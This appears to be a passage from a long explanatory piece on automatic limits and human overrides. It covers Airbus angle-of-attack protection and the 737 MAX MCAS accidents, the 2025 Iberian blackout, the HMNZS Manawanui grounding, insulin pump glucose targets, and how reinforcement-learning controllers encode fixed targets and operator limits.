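At 26 degrees, the aircraft would have been far beyond the stall. The computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. High angle-of-attack protection contributed 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed the other 6. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

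The captain regained control once the false angle no longer affected the calculation, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in all. It pitched down again less than three minutes later, though not as severely. This time the computers detected faults in their own control of the elevators, and the system reverted to alternate law, which removed the high angle-of-attack protection. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand, using the standby instruments, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

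With a soft limit, the captain's pull might have reduced the first pitch-down, because the elevators could move as much as 30 degrees nose-up. But some of the injuries would probably have happened before he could react. The more basic fault was in the data processing, which Airbus redesigned so that false data from any one unit can't affect the result (ATSB, 2011).

The event was also rare, the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Airbus had also limited the danger near the ground. Below 500 feet, the high angle-of-attack protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected a spike that lasted that long. In simulations starting just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

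### The A321 near Bilbao

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing away from Bilbao, Spain, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees, a normal angle at the time. The BFU's report traces a later false stall indication to these frozen readings.

AlphaProt and AlphaMax both decrease as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound) rises, so AlphaProt fell towards the frozen reading as the A321 accelerated. The pilots saw this on the airspeed display as a rapidly rising band of low speeds to avoid. The co-pilot reduced the climb rate from 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft accelerate. The higher Mach number lowered AlphaProt further, although accelerating would have been the right response to a real loss of speed.

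The autopilot would have disengaged by itself only when the angle-of-attack reading was one degree above AlphaProt, but the co-pilot disengaged it earlier, at Mach 0.675. AlphaProt was then 4.2 degrees and the frozen reading was 0.3 degrees above it, so the protection took effect at once and lowered the nose. In an ordinary feedback loop, lowering the nose would have reduced the error, but the sensors were stuck, so the error remained and the nose kept going down.

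The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the descent rate still reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, he said that the aircraft was barely responding, and the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. This commanded AlphaMax, which had been 5.8 degrees at Mach 0.675, and was enough to raise the nose as long as AlphaMax remained above the frozen reading. The captain levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet, and then had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to stay level.

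At a higher Mach number, AlphaMax could have fallen below 4.5 degrees too. Even full back stick would then have commanded a smaller angle than the sensors were indicating, so the nose would have continued to drop. Airbus later warned operators that this could happen.

The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, so they exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off air data unit 3. This made no difference because the computers had already rejected that unit's data for disagreeing with the other two, although its sensor was the only one working properly. After looking at the readings, the technicians realised that sensors 1 and 2 had probably frozen, and suggested switching off unit 2. When the crew did so, the system reverted to alternate law and the protection stopped. It had taken 55 minutes to find this override, but the captain no longer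 had to hold the stick back and the crew could engage the autopilot again.

In December 2014, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, and European regulators made the procedure compulsory. The procedure lets pilots override the protection indirectly, by removing the data it needs. Pilots who know the procedure can do this quickly. Airbus called it provisional while working on a permanent solution.

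### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has conventional controls, without the 777's fly-by-wire soft limits, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acts automatically on angle of attack. The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those of the previous 737, and in tight turns or near a stall they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. MCAS corrects this by tilting the stabiliser to lower the nose, so the pilot has to pull harder (FAA, 2020). It works only in manual flight with the flaps up.

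MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, so a full command took about nine seconds. The original version used only one angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor kept reading too high, the pilot could get into this cycle:

1. MCAS trims the nose down.
2. The pilot presses the electric trim switch on the control wheel to trim it back up.
3. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS resets.
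4. Five seconds later, MCAS trims the nose down again by the full amount, wherever the stabiliser already is.

If the pilot undid only 1 degree after each 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser would be 5.5 degrees out of position after the third command. The elevators would eventually be too weak to compensate, as happened at Nagoya in 1994.

Pulling the column back, which is a pilot's natural reaction, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling far enough operated a cutout switch that interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had MCAS bypass this switch because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling. The trim switch on the control wheel interrupted MCAS only temporarily.

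To disable MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots had to use the trim cutout switches on the centre console. The switches also cut off the electric trim motor, so the pilots had to turn a trim wheel by hand. The FAA later made Boeing measure the force this took, because of concerns that it had contributed to the accidents.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, MCAS activated repeatedly on a false reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* states that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS or on how to disable it.

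The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure without knowing about it beforehand. It ordered a revised procedure and told Boeing to work on the software, but let the model keep flying. One crew's success was weak evidence for that decision, because it showed that recovery was possible but not how many other crews would manage it. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash.

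### What the FAA accepted in 2020

In November 2020, the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to return to service with these changes:

| Problem | Change | What it cures |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5° | False activation by a bent, broken or badly calibrated sensor |
| Using the trim switch reset MCAS | MCAS activates only once until the angle of attack has fallen below its threshold | Repeated nose-down trim |
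| MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser | MCAS stops at a position that leaves the pilot enough elevator | Trim that the pilot can't counter with the column |
| A computer fault could drive the stabiliser | Two flight control computers check each other's trim commands | A runaway that the pilots would have to stop quickly |

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 order and required the new software. Boeing also made the alert for disagreeing sensors, which had previously worked only if the airline bought an optional angle-of-attack display, work on every aircraft. Pilots received new training and eight new or revised checklists.

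Comparing two sensors can't show which one is right, so the system switches MCAS off when they disagree. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that this is acceptable because the aircraft flies safely without MCAS. The FAA still requires MCAS for certification, but a crew can continue a flight without it.

Leeham News also points out that small changes to MCAS were enough to make a false activation harmless, which makes the original design harder to excuse. The limits on repetition and total movement are at least as important as the second sensor, because they still work if the comparison between sensors misses a fault. The A321's two frozen sensors were within half a degree of each other, so a check for a 5.5-degree disagreement would have accepted both.

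After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had relied on crews to follow a procedure in time. It now required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly they followed it.

### When the protection is missing

Switching protection off after a sensor fault avoids false activations but leaves the pilots with more to do. Air France 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed probes and the control system had reverted to alternate law, which lacks the normal stall protection, when the pilots pulled the nose up.

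Protection can also be missing without the crew knowing. On 27 November 2008, an A320 stalled off Perpignan in France during low-speed checks at fairly low altitude, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. They were relying on a limit that could not work without those sensors.

On 6 July 2026, an air data failure put British Airways Flight 919, an A320 from Düsseldorf, into alternate law as it approached London Heathrow. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports that a stall warning led the crew to abandon the approach. They held while they worked through their checklists, then tried again. The incident is still under investigation.

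During the second approach, another stall warning sounded at about 3,000 feet. The crew made what the AAIB called a "potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre", and the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet before they stabilised it. They declared a mayday and landed without injuries or damage.

The AAIB has not said that the aircraft stalled or that a pilot made a mistake, although some newspapers have reported both. It also has not established what caused the air data failure. If the warnings were genuine, the aircraft was close to a stall that normal law is designed to prevent. If they were false, the crew gave up about 800 feet near the ground because of bad data, though they had good reason to respond. Either way, the failure left the crew with more to judge for themselves when they had little height to spare.

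### Speed limits that affect the structure

US regulators are also deciding how far a manufacturer can rely on automatic protection when designing the airframe. In February 2025, the FAA proposed special conditions (rules for features that existing regulations don't cover) for the Gulfstream GVII-G400, a business jet with an automatic system that prevents it from going too fast in a dive.

An aircraft's structure has to withstand a design dive speed, which manufacturers normally calculate from a 20-second upset. Gulfstream's system can begin to recover before the 20 seconds are over, so the jet would not gain as much speed. PolicyRisk's *Gulfstream Jets Get Auto-Speed Brakes* (2025) summarises the proposal, which would use the higher of the speeds reached in two manoeuvres:

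- The aircraft pitches 7.5 degrees nose-down for 20 seconds, with the pilot using up to full pitch control, and then recovers at 1.5 g.
- The aircraft accelerates through its design cruising speed in a 15-degree dive, or the steepest dive the system allows. The recovery, also at 1.5 g, starts at least three seconds after the high-speed warning.

A soft limit would probably help a manufacturer less than a hard one, because the pilot may use full pitch control in the 7.5-degree manoeuvre. If the pilot could push through the limit, the aircraft would reach a higher speed and need a stronger structure. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to prefer hard limits, whatever they think of pilots' judgement.

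Failures that reduce the speed margin would have to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 100 jets, each flying 500 hours a year, could therefore have one about every two years. After a failure, the system would have to alert the pilots, who would have to fly below a reduced maximum speed that restored the margin. Similarly, a higher minimum speed could help an aircraft that has lost its stall protection. It would be less useful after a failure like the one near Heathrow if the airspeed reading was also unreliable.

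### Which limits should be hard

The industry has not settled on either hard or soft limits. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes a safety programme that asks manufacturers to include protection against low speed and excessive bank in new designs, and accepts either kind of limit. It notes that no turboprop has fly-by-wire protection, and asks turboprop manufacturers to provide similar benefits as far as they can. It is hard to tell from accident rates which approach is safer, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in much more than their limits.

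Whether pilots should be able to exceed a limit probably depends on the quantity, and the case for letting them is stronger for load than for angle of attack. Exceeding the stall angle reduces lift, so pilots almost never have a reason to do it on purpose, and a hard limit does no harm as long as the reading is correct. Exceeding the load limit can occasionally help, because the structure has a margin and the wings may still be able to produce more lift.

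Angle of attack is harder to measure reliably than load. Its vanes are outside the aircraft, where they can freeze or hit a bird, while the instruments that measure load are inside. Pilots can't always tell whether a reading is false, and those on China Airlines 006 distrusted attitude displays that were correct. If an A321 pilot could cancel the protection by pulling harder, that would have solved the problem near Bilbao, but a startled pilot who pulled hard in a real stall would lose the protection.

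A hard limit on angle of attack therefore needs a check beyond agreement between similar sensors. Near Bilbao, two sensors gave constant readings for several minutes while the aircraft climbed and accelerated, which software could have flagged. It could also have estimated the angle from weight, airspeed and load. If the estimate and the sensors disagreed, the system could alert the crew and stop lowering the nose. Pilots would still need a quick way to switch the protection off from memory, because the estimate could be wrong too. A dedicated switch would be better than making them work out which air data units to turn off while the aircraft descends at 4,000 feet per minute.

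## Fixed targets in insulin pumps, power plants and ships, 2016 to 2026

Outside aviation, software also holds quantities at fixed targets, and the person who most needs to change a target may be unable to do so in time. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which US regulators approved in 2016, let its wearer raise the glucose target temporarily but never lower it. In April 2025, most Spanish wind and solar plants were following a fixed ratio that the grid operator could not change within seconds, and the grid collapsed. The crew of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui could have released their autopilot at any time before the ship hit a reef in October 2024, but they did not know it was on.

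### One glucose target, then several

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated pump reads a sensor under the skin every five minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin to bring glucose towards a target. The 670G's target was 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Wearers could temporarily raise it to 150, usually for exercise, which tends to lower glucose. They still had to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

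The pump controls glucose by varying insulin delivery, but it can only add insulin, not remove it. Each dose keeps working for several hours. If glucose is falling too fast, the pump can only stop delivery, so changing the target works slowly. Doctors usually advise setting the higher target an hour or two before exercise, because a change at the start comes too late to affect the insulin already in the body.

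The 670G also stopped adjusting insulin automatically if it had been delivering at its upper limit for hours or if the sensor readings became unreliable. Unlike Aeromexico's autothrottle in 1979, it alerted the wearer when this happened. It then delivered insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes before returning to manual settings.

Three studies show how people fared at different targets. Bergenstal and colleagues (2016), in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 124 people on the 670G for three months. Carlson and colleagues (2022) ran the main US trial of its successor, the 780G, with 157 people. Forlenza and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 69,902 users of a rival pump, the Omnipod 5. "In range" means between 70 and 180 mg/dL:

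| Pump | Target (mg/dL) | Time in range | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670G trial, before | None | 66.7% | 5.9% |
| 670G trial, during | 120 | 72.2% | 3.3% |
| 780G trial, before | Varied | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| 780G trial, during | 100 and 120 | 74.5% | 2.3% |
| Omnipod 5 users | 110 | About 69% | About 1% |
| Omnipod 5 users | 120 | About 61% | About 1% |
| Omnipod 5 users | 130 to 150 | About 54% | About 1% |

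Some of the gap between targets in the Omnipod figures probably comes from who chose which setting. Users picked their own targets, and higher ones were more common among children, whose glucose is harder to control. The 780G trial is a better test because the same people used both targets, for about 45 days each. They spent 75.4 per cent of the time in range at a target of 100 and, by implication, a little under 74 per cent at 120, a difference of less than half an hour a day. Neither the 670G nor the 780G trial had a separate control group, so some of the improvement over the earlier period may have come from the extra attention participants received.

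There was a good case for a single target in 2016. Very low glucose can make a person confused or unconscious within the hour, while moderately high glucose causes damage over years. A lower target also leaves less room for sensor error. If the sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high, a pump set to 120 will take the true level to 90, and one set to 100 will take it to 70, the edge of the low range. The trial results also applied directly to every user because they all had the same target.

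A single fixed target didn't suit people whose needs differed from the average, such as pregnant women, who need lower glucose, and people who live alone and can't feel a low coming on. Later pumps let users choose from a short list of targets. The 780G offers 100, 110 and 120 mg/dL, and the Omnipod 5 launched with five targets from 110 to 150, which users can vary by time of day. A short list seems the right compromise, since the manufacturer can test every setting and the wearer can still change a target that doesn't suit them.

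### A fixed ratio on the Spanish grid

A power plant's controls affect many people besides its owner. On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), it was the first major blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which measures the back-and-forth flow of energy as coils and capacitors store it and return it twice in every cycle. This flow does no useful work, but a plant raises the voltage nearby when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so each region has to control its own voltage.

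The power factor is the share of a plant's total electrical flow that does useful work. If a plant keeps its power factor fixed, its reactive power is always the same fraction of its output:

Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))

A plant held at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs reactive power equal to 0.203 times its output, so at 100 megawatts (MW) it absorbs about 20 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). It absorbs the same amount when the grid voltage is low, which lowers the voltage further, and when the voltage is high and absorbing more would help. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 MVAr, and the voltage rises.

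The plant's equipment could absorb much more reactive power. Solar plants and most wind plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose limit applies to √(P² + Q²), where P is real power and Q is reactive power. An inverter just large enough for 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98 could in principle absorb about 89 MVAr at 50 MW, nearly nine times what the fixed ratio requires.

### Ninety seconds in April

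From 12:03 the grid had two bouts of oscillation in power and voltage. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, damped them by reconnecting ten transmission lines, cutting exports to France and switching off some reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power). These measures also raised the voltage.

A transmission line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, and its inductance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. Halving the current cuts absorption by three-quarters, while raising the voltage from 400 to 435 kilovolts (kV) increases production by 18 per cent. Lightly loaded lines therefore push an already high voltage higher.

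From 12:32:00 to 12:32:48, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. If all of them had been absorbing at a power factor of 0.98, the grid would have lost about 100 MVAr of absorption. Then plants began to disconnect. The association of European grid operators, in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), picks out three large losses:

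| Time | Where | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Five provinces | 928 MW |

At the same ratio, losing these plants would have removed another 400 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Each loss also reduced the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which made more plants disconnect. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the Iberian grid collapsed seconds later.

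Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls, started at about 12:33:19. It addresses a shortage of power, but it made the high voltage worse because the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

### How much the fixed power factor mattered

ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from unaffected grid operators, found no single root cause. The fixed power factor is one branch of its diagram of causes, and several others are about as important:

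- Conventional plants, which were supposed to control voltage, often absorbed less than 75 per cent of the reactive power asked of them. They faced no financial penalty for this.
- At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand, and there was no time.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while Portugal's limit was 420, so there was little margin before plants disconnected.
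- Many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or suit the grid. Some disconnected while the transmission voltage was still within its limit.

Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations suggest larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Wind and solar plants were generating about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, so they were the obvious source of those reserves. They were also concentrated in the south-west, where few conventional plants were running.

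Neighbouring Portugal also has plenty of renewables, but its wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control voltage. None of its generators disconnected until Spain's cascade was well under way. The comparison is rough and doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed power factor, because Portugal also kept its voltage within a tighter range.

The plants' owners had mostly been following the rules. Red Eléctrica traces the fixed power factor to a royal decree of 2014. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy said that renewables were not legally allowed to help control voltage at the time. According to EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required plants to be capable of voltage control but had never used that capability. The equipment could override the fixed power factor, but nobody had the authority or a communication link to use the override.

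### The link that kept exporting

To counter the oscillations, Red Eléctrica also switched a direct-current link to France to a mode that held its flow constant. The link had previously been set to behave like an ordinary power line, with its flow responding to conditions at both ends. Spain therefore kept exporting through the link as Spanish plants disconnected, and for about 2.4 seconds after the last alternating-current line to France had disconnected.

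Red Eléctrica (2025) defends the change as part of a protocol agreed with RTE, the French operator. It says that constant power has damped oscillations well for years, and that using it did not deprive Spain of any European support. The claim about damping is reasonable, but the claim about support is harder to accept in full, because a link with a fixed export cannot reduce that export to help a neighbouring grid in trouble.

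However, the link probably made little difference to the outcome. Spain's voltage was too high before it ran short of power, and lower exports would have reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. A more useful criticism is that the link was still in the mode chosen to deal with the second oscillation, which had ended about ten minutes before the collapse.

### Changing the target at hundreds of plants

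Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, approved a new voltage control service in June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. Plants could volunteer to follow voltage or reactive power targets that Red Eléctrica sends in real time. By January 2026, 334 plants had applied, 77 had taken the tests and 35 had passed.

In late September 2025, Red Eléctrica saw sudden voltage changes when plants still running at a fixed power factor abruptly changed their output. CNMC's *Resolución por la que se modifican los procedimientos de operación eléctricos* (2026) attributes this partly to the growing number of such plants and to trading in 15-minute blocks, with prices that sometimes go negative. A plant that stops selling when the price drops also stops absorbing reactive power. The regulator first required more plants to change their output gradually, which slows the voltage changes but keeps the plants at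 a fixed power factor.

The regulator acknowledged that the most effective measure would be to require gradual changes and active voltage control from every plant. It did not impose this, because older plants would have had to invest in new equipment. Many plants could control voltage but had no means of receiving live targets, so in March 2026 Red Eléctrica offered them a fixed target for voltage or reactive power instead. CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) wrote this option into the rules. For a plant that absorbs 20 MVAr at 100 MW, the choices compare as follows:

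| What the plant holds | If output halves | If grid voltage rises | Who can change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power factor of 0.98 | Absorbs 10 MVAr | No response | Plant owner, within the rules |
| Reactive power, fixed target | Still absorbs 20 MVAr | No response | Grid operator, with long notice |
| Voltage, fixed target | Absorbs what the voltage requires | Absorbs more, up to its limit | Grid operator, with long notice |
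| Voltage or reactive power, live target | Depends on the target | Absorbs more, by itself or on request | Grid operator, in real time |

In an emergency like that of April 2025, a fixed voltage target is much better than a fixed reactive power target, because the plant responds to voltage changes without waiting for an instruction. A fixed reactive power target only stops changes in the plant's output from disturbing the voltage, yet the rules treat the two as the same option.

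Plants on a fixed target are not paid for the service or penalized for failing to provide it, so owners can join easily but have little reason to perform well. A solar plant also has to buy electricity to absorb reactive power at night. The June 2026 resolution raised the incentive for following live targets, which should help, but the regulator left a broader revision of the rules for later.

### HMNZS Manawanui

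On 5 October 2024, the ship Manawanui was surveying the seabed off Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. Two azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction, drove and steered the ship. In autopilot, the starboard thruster steered to hold a heading, while the port thruster pointed straight ahead or astern.

The officer of the watch had been switching between autopilot and hand control as the ship moved from one survey line to the next. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used the ship's recorder to reconstruct the last line:

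| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Autopilot on, holding 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | Officer moves the controls to turn right, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:53 | He orders a 90° thruster angle and about 75% power |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | He orders full power astern, and the thrusters keep pushing ahead |
| 18:17:59 | Ship first hits the reef, at about 10.7 knots |
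| 18:18:23 | Officer reports that he has shut the engines down |
| 18:27:40 | Crew disengage the autopilot and regain control |

The ship had been moving at about 6 knots. Its acceleration suggests that the officer's power orders reached the thrusters but his direction orders did not, so adding power to stop the ship made it go faster. Similarly, at Nagoya in 1994, the first officer's push moved the elevators but not the stabiliser.

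At 6 knots, the ship would have covered the last half nautical mile in about five minutes, but it hit the reef a little over three minutes after the first failed turn. That was still plenty of time to disengage the autopilot, but the crew thought the thrusters had failed. Nearly ten minutes after the grounding, someone on the bridge said, "it was in auto and I didn't realise". Everyone abandoned the ship safely, and it caught fire and sank.

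The court found that the direct cause was a series of human errors. It found no steering or control failure, and it listed twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision and distraction. The supervising officer had not finished his thruster training, and neither he nor the captain held the navy's qualification for that particular ship. The officer of the watch did hold it, and he had taken the ship out of autopilot for turns at 18:04 and 18:11. His failure to do so at 18:14 looks like a slip that anyone who switches modes every few minutes will eventually make. About a minute earlier, he had been discussing breakdown drills with his supervisor.

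Poor training better explains what came next. The crew didn't take the ship out of autopilot, which was the first step in the drill for a thruster failure. Doing so would have worked even though they had misdiagnosed the problem.

The court did not list the design of the controls among the contributing factors, which seems an omission. The recorder logged both the thruster angle the officer ordered and the actual angle, and the two were far apart for two minutes before the grounding. That difference could have triggered an alarm. The autopilot could also have disconnected once the officer had held a large opposing order for several seconds, longer than an accidental knock on a lever would last. Many aircraft autopilots similarly disconnect when a pilot pushes hard enough against them.

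### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Manawanui closely fits the aviation pattern, with mode confusion followed by an override that only partly worked. The insulin pump fits less well. An aircraft responds within seconds when a pilot lowers the nose, but someone who switches off a pump still has insulin in their body that will act for several hours. Disconnecting an automatic system is a weak override when its effects continue after it stops. The pump wearer therefore needs a warning based on predicted glucose, and may need to eat sugar, which the pump can't supply.

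In one respect the Spanish plants resembled an autopilot in vertical speed mode, which holds the climb rate and lets the airspeed vary. The plants held their ratio of reactive to active power, let the voltage vary, and disconnected when it passed a limit. A pilot can take over when an autopilot disconnects, but a plant that disconnects to protect its own equipment also stops absorbing reactive power, which pushes neighbouring plants closer to their own limits. Protection settings that are sensible for each plant can therefore harm the grid if many plants set them too tightly.

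No one was in a pilot's position, either. Red Eléctrica could see the grid's voltage but did not control most of the plants, and the owners who did control them had no duty to respond to the voltage. Many small rooftop systems also disconnected, and their owners had no way to know that it mattered. Only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the opening of the lines to France. Even a grid operator with full authority could not have telephoned hundreds of owners in that time, so the plants' controllers had to be programmed with the right response beforehand.

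Voltage control at individual plants has its own risks. A manufacturer can test an autopilot on the aircraft it will control, but a plant's voltage controller has to work alongside thousands of others, and Bialek warns that engineers do not yet understand well how so many inverters behave together. Investigators traced the first oscillation on 28 April to the controls of a single renewable plant. That is a good reason to test each plant before it starts following live targets, even though testing had cleared only 35 of them by January 2026. Fixed voltage targets are a sensible stopgap for the rest, provided Red Eléctrica introduces them gradually and watches for new oscillations.

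## Learned controllers and the targets set in training

An engineer can see from an autopilot's control equations which quantity it holds. A learned controller is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted. None of these numbers has a label such as "target airspeed". The engineers may have specified the target only in the score used during training, where an operator can't change it. By 2018, Google had let a learned system control the cooling of several data centres. Tesla's driver assistance also relies on trained networks, and in October 2025 the company removed the setting that let drivers choose exactly how far the car could exceed the speed limit.

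### From a reward to a controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by scoring the results of its actions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. Their system had the usual four parts:

- The state is what the controller measures, here 50 readings such as temperatures and water flows, taken every five minutes.
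- The action is what it sets, here 12 settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running.
- The reward is the score for each step, here minus the energy that the plant used in those five minutes.
- The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A common method works like this:

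1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Use the records to fit a value function, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state.
3. Change the policy so that it chooses actions with higher estimates.
4. Repeat until the total stops improving.

Engineers can train a policy on the real equipment, in a simulator or from old records. After training, the policy usually computes its actions from the measurements alone, so editing the reward has no effect on the controller until someone retrains it.

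### A reward with a fixed weight

Suppose an engineer trains a flight policy with the reward

−(speed error)² − w × (height error)²

with the errors in metres per second and metres. The airliner from the earlier examples is flying at 200 m/s, and its engines can sustain a climb of 4 m/s, but its target height is rising at 6 m/s. If its spare power stays the same, its energy height falls behind by 2 metres every second. After 100 seconds it is 200 metres short, and the policy can divide that shortfall between height and speed:

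height error + (V/g) × speed error ≈ 200 m

At this speed V/g is about 20.4, so giving up 1 m/s of speed saves 20.4 metres of height. The penalty is smallest when a further exchange of speed for height would no longer reduce it, which happens when

speed error = w × (V/g) × height error

The weight therefore determines which target gives way:

| w | Height error that costs as much as 1 m/s | Height error after 100 s | Speed error after 100 s |
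|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 m | 192 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.01 | 10 m | 39 m | 7.9 m/s |
| 1 | 1 m | 0.5 m | 9.8 m/s |

The smallest value of w produces behavior close to airspeed hold, and the largest produces behavior close to vertical speed mode with the thrust at its limit. An ArduPilot or PX4 operator can make a similar choice by changing the speed weight. If the engineer fixed w during training, the operator of the learned policy can't change it, because the network has no separate setting for it.

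None of these weights sets a minimum speed. With w at 0.01, the airliner would be about 24 m/s too slow after five minutes and still slowing. The engineer could add a heavy penalty for low speed, but the policy would still trade it off against the other penalties.

The training conditions matter as much as the weight w. If the simulated engines always had power in reserve, a good policy could keep both errors near zero whatever the value of w. Training would then provide no evidence about which error the policy should allow to grow when the engines reach full thrust. The policy would still do something at that point, but no one could predict what from the reward or the network's parameters.

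### Making the target or the weight an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes the target as an input, alongside the measurements. During training, the program keeps changing the target and scores the policy against the current one, so a single network learns to reach many heights and speeds. The operator can then enter a new target in flight, as on an ordinary autopilot.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning can similarly let the operator choose the weight w after training. It scores the speed error and the height error separately and trains for many ways of combining them. This can produce a set of policies for the operator to choose from, or one policy that takes w as an input. If a policy takes both the target height and w as inputs, the operator could lower the target height or change w to give priority to holding speed.

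The operator's choice is dependable only within the range of w covered in training. If w varied between 0.0001 and 0.01, the operator could choose a height error anywhere between 192 and 39 metres in the example. A value of 1 is outside that range. The network might behave as it does at 0.01 or do something unrelated, so the controls should reject the entry.

A policy might have trained at low speeds and at high altitudes but never at both together, where an aircraft is most likely to stall. Checking each input against its own training range would miss this gap, so combinations of inputs need checking too.

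### Cooling systems and their limits

Engineers can also keep the operator's limits outside the network. Google started in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings for staff to apply. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings at around 40 per cent of the cooling energy. Staff found applying the recommendations too much work, so Google let the system act directly.

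*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two layers of limits on the AI. The AI must choose actions within limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checks the instruction against its own list. Operators can leave AI control at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety. Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 to about 30 per cent.

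It is not certain that Google's controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example without a public primary source, because the description would also fit a controller that only predicts the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning is likely, though, because Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, call their own algorithm similar to Google's. For operators, where the limits are located matters more than what the method is called.

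Luo and colleagues describe the limits in more detail. Their system had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as keeping a water temperature below 45°F. Every five minutes it did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 possible actions that respected the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited measurements for each one.
3. It discarded any action for which the average prediction, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, broke a limit.
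4. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement. About 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising but less certain action to gather data.

The limits were in a configuration file, separate from the networks' predictions, so changing one from 45°F to 44°F would not require new training. However, facility managers had never had to write down every limit so exactly, and some combinations of limits left no permissible action. When that happened, the plant's ordinary controller took over.

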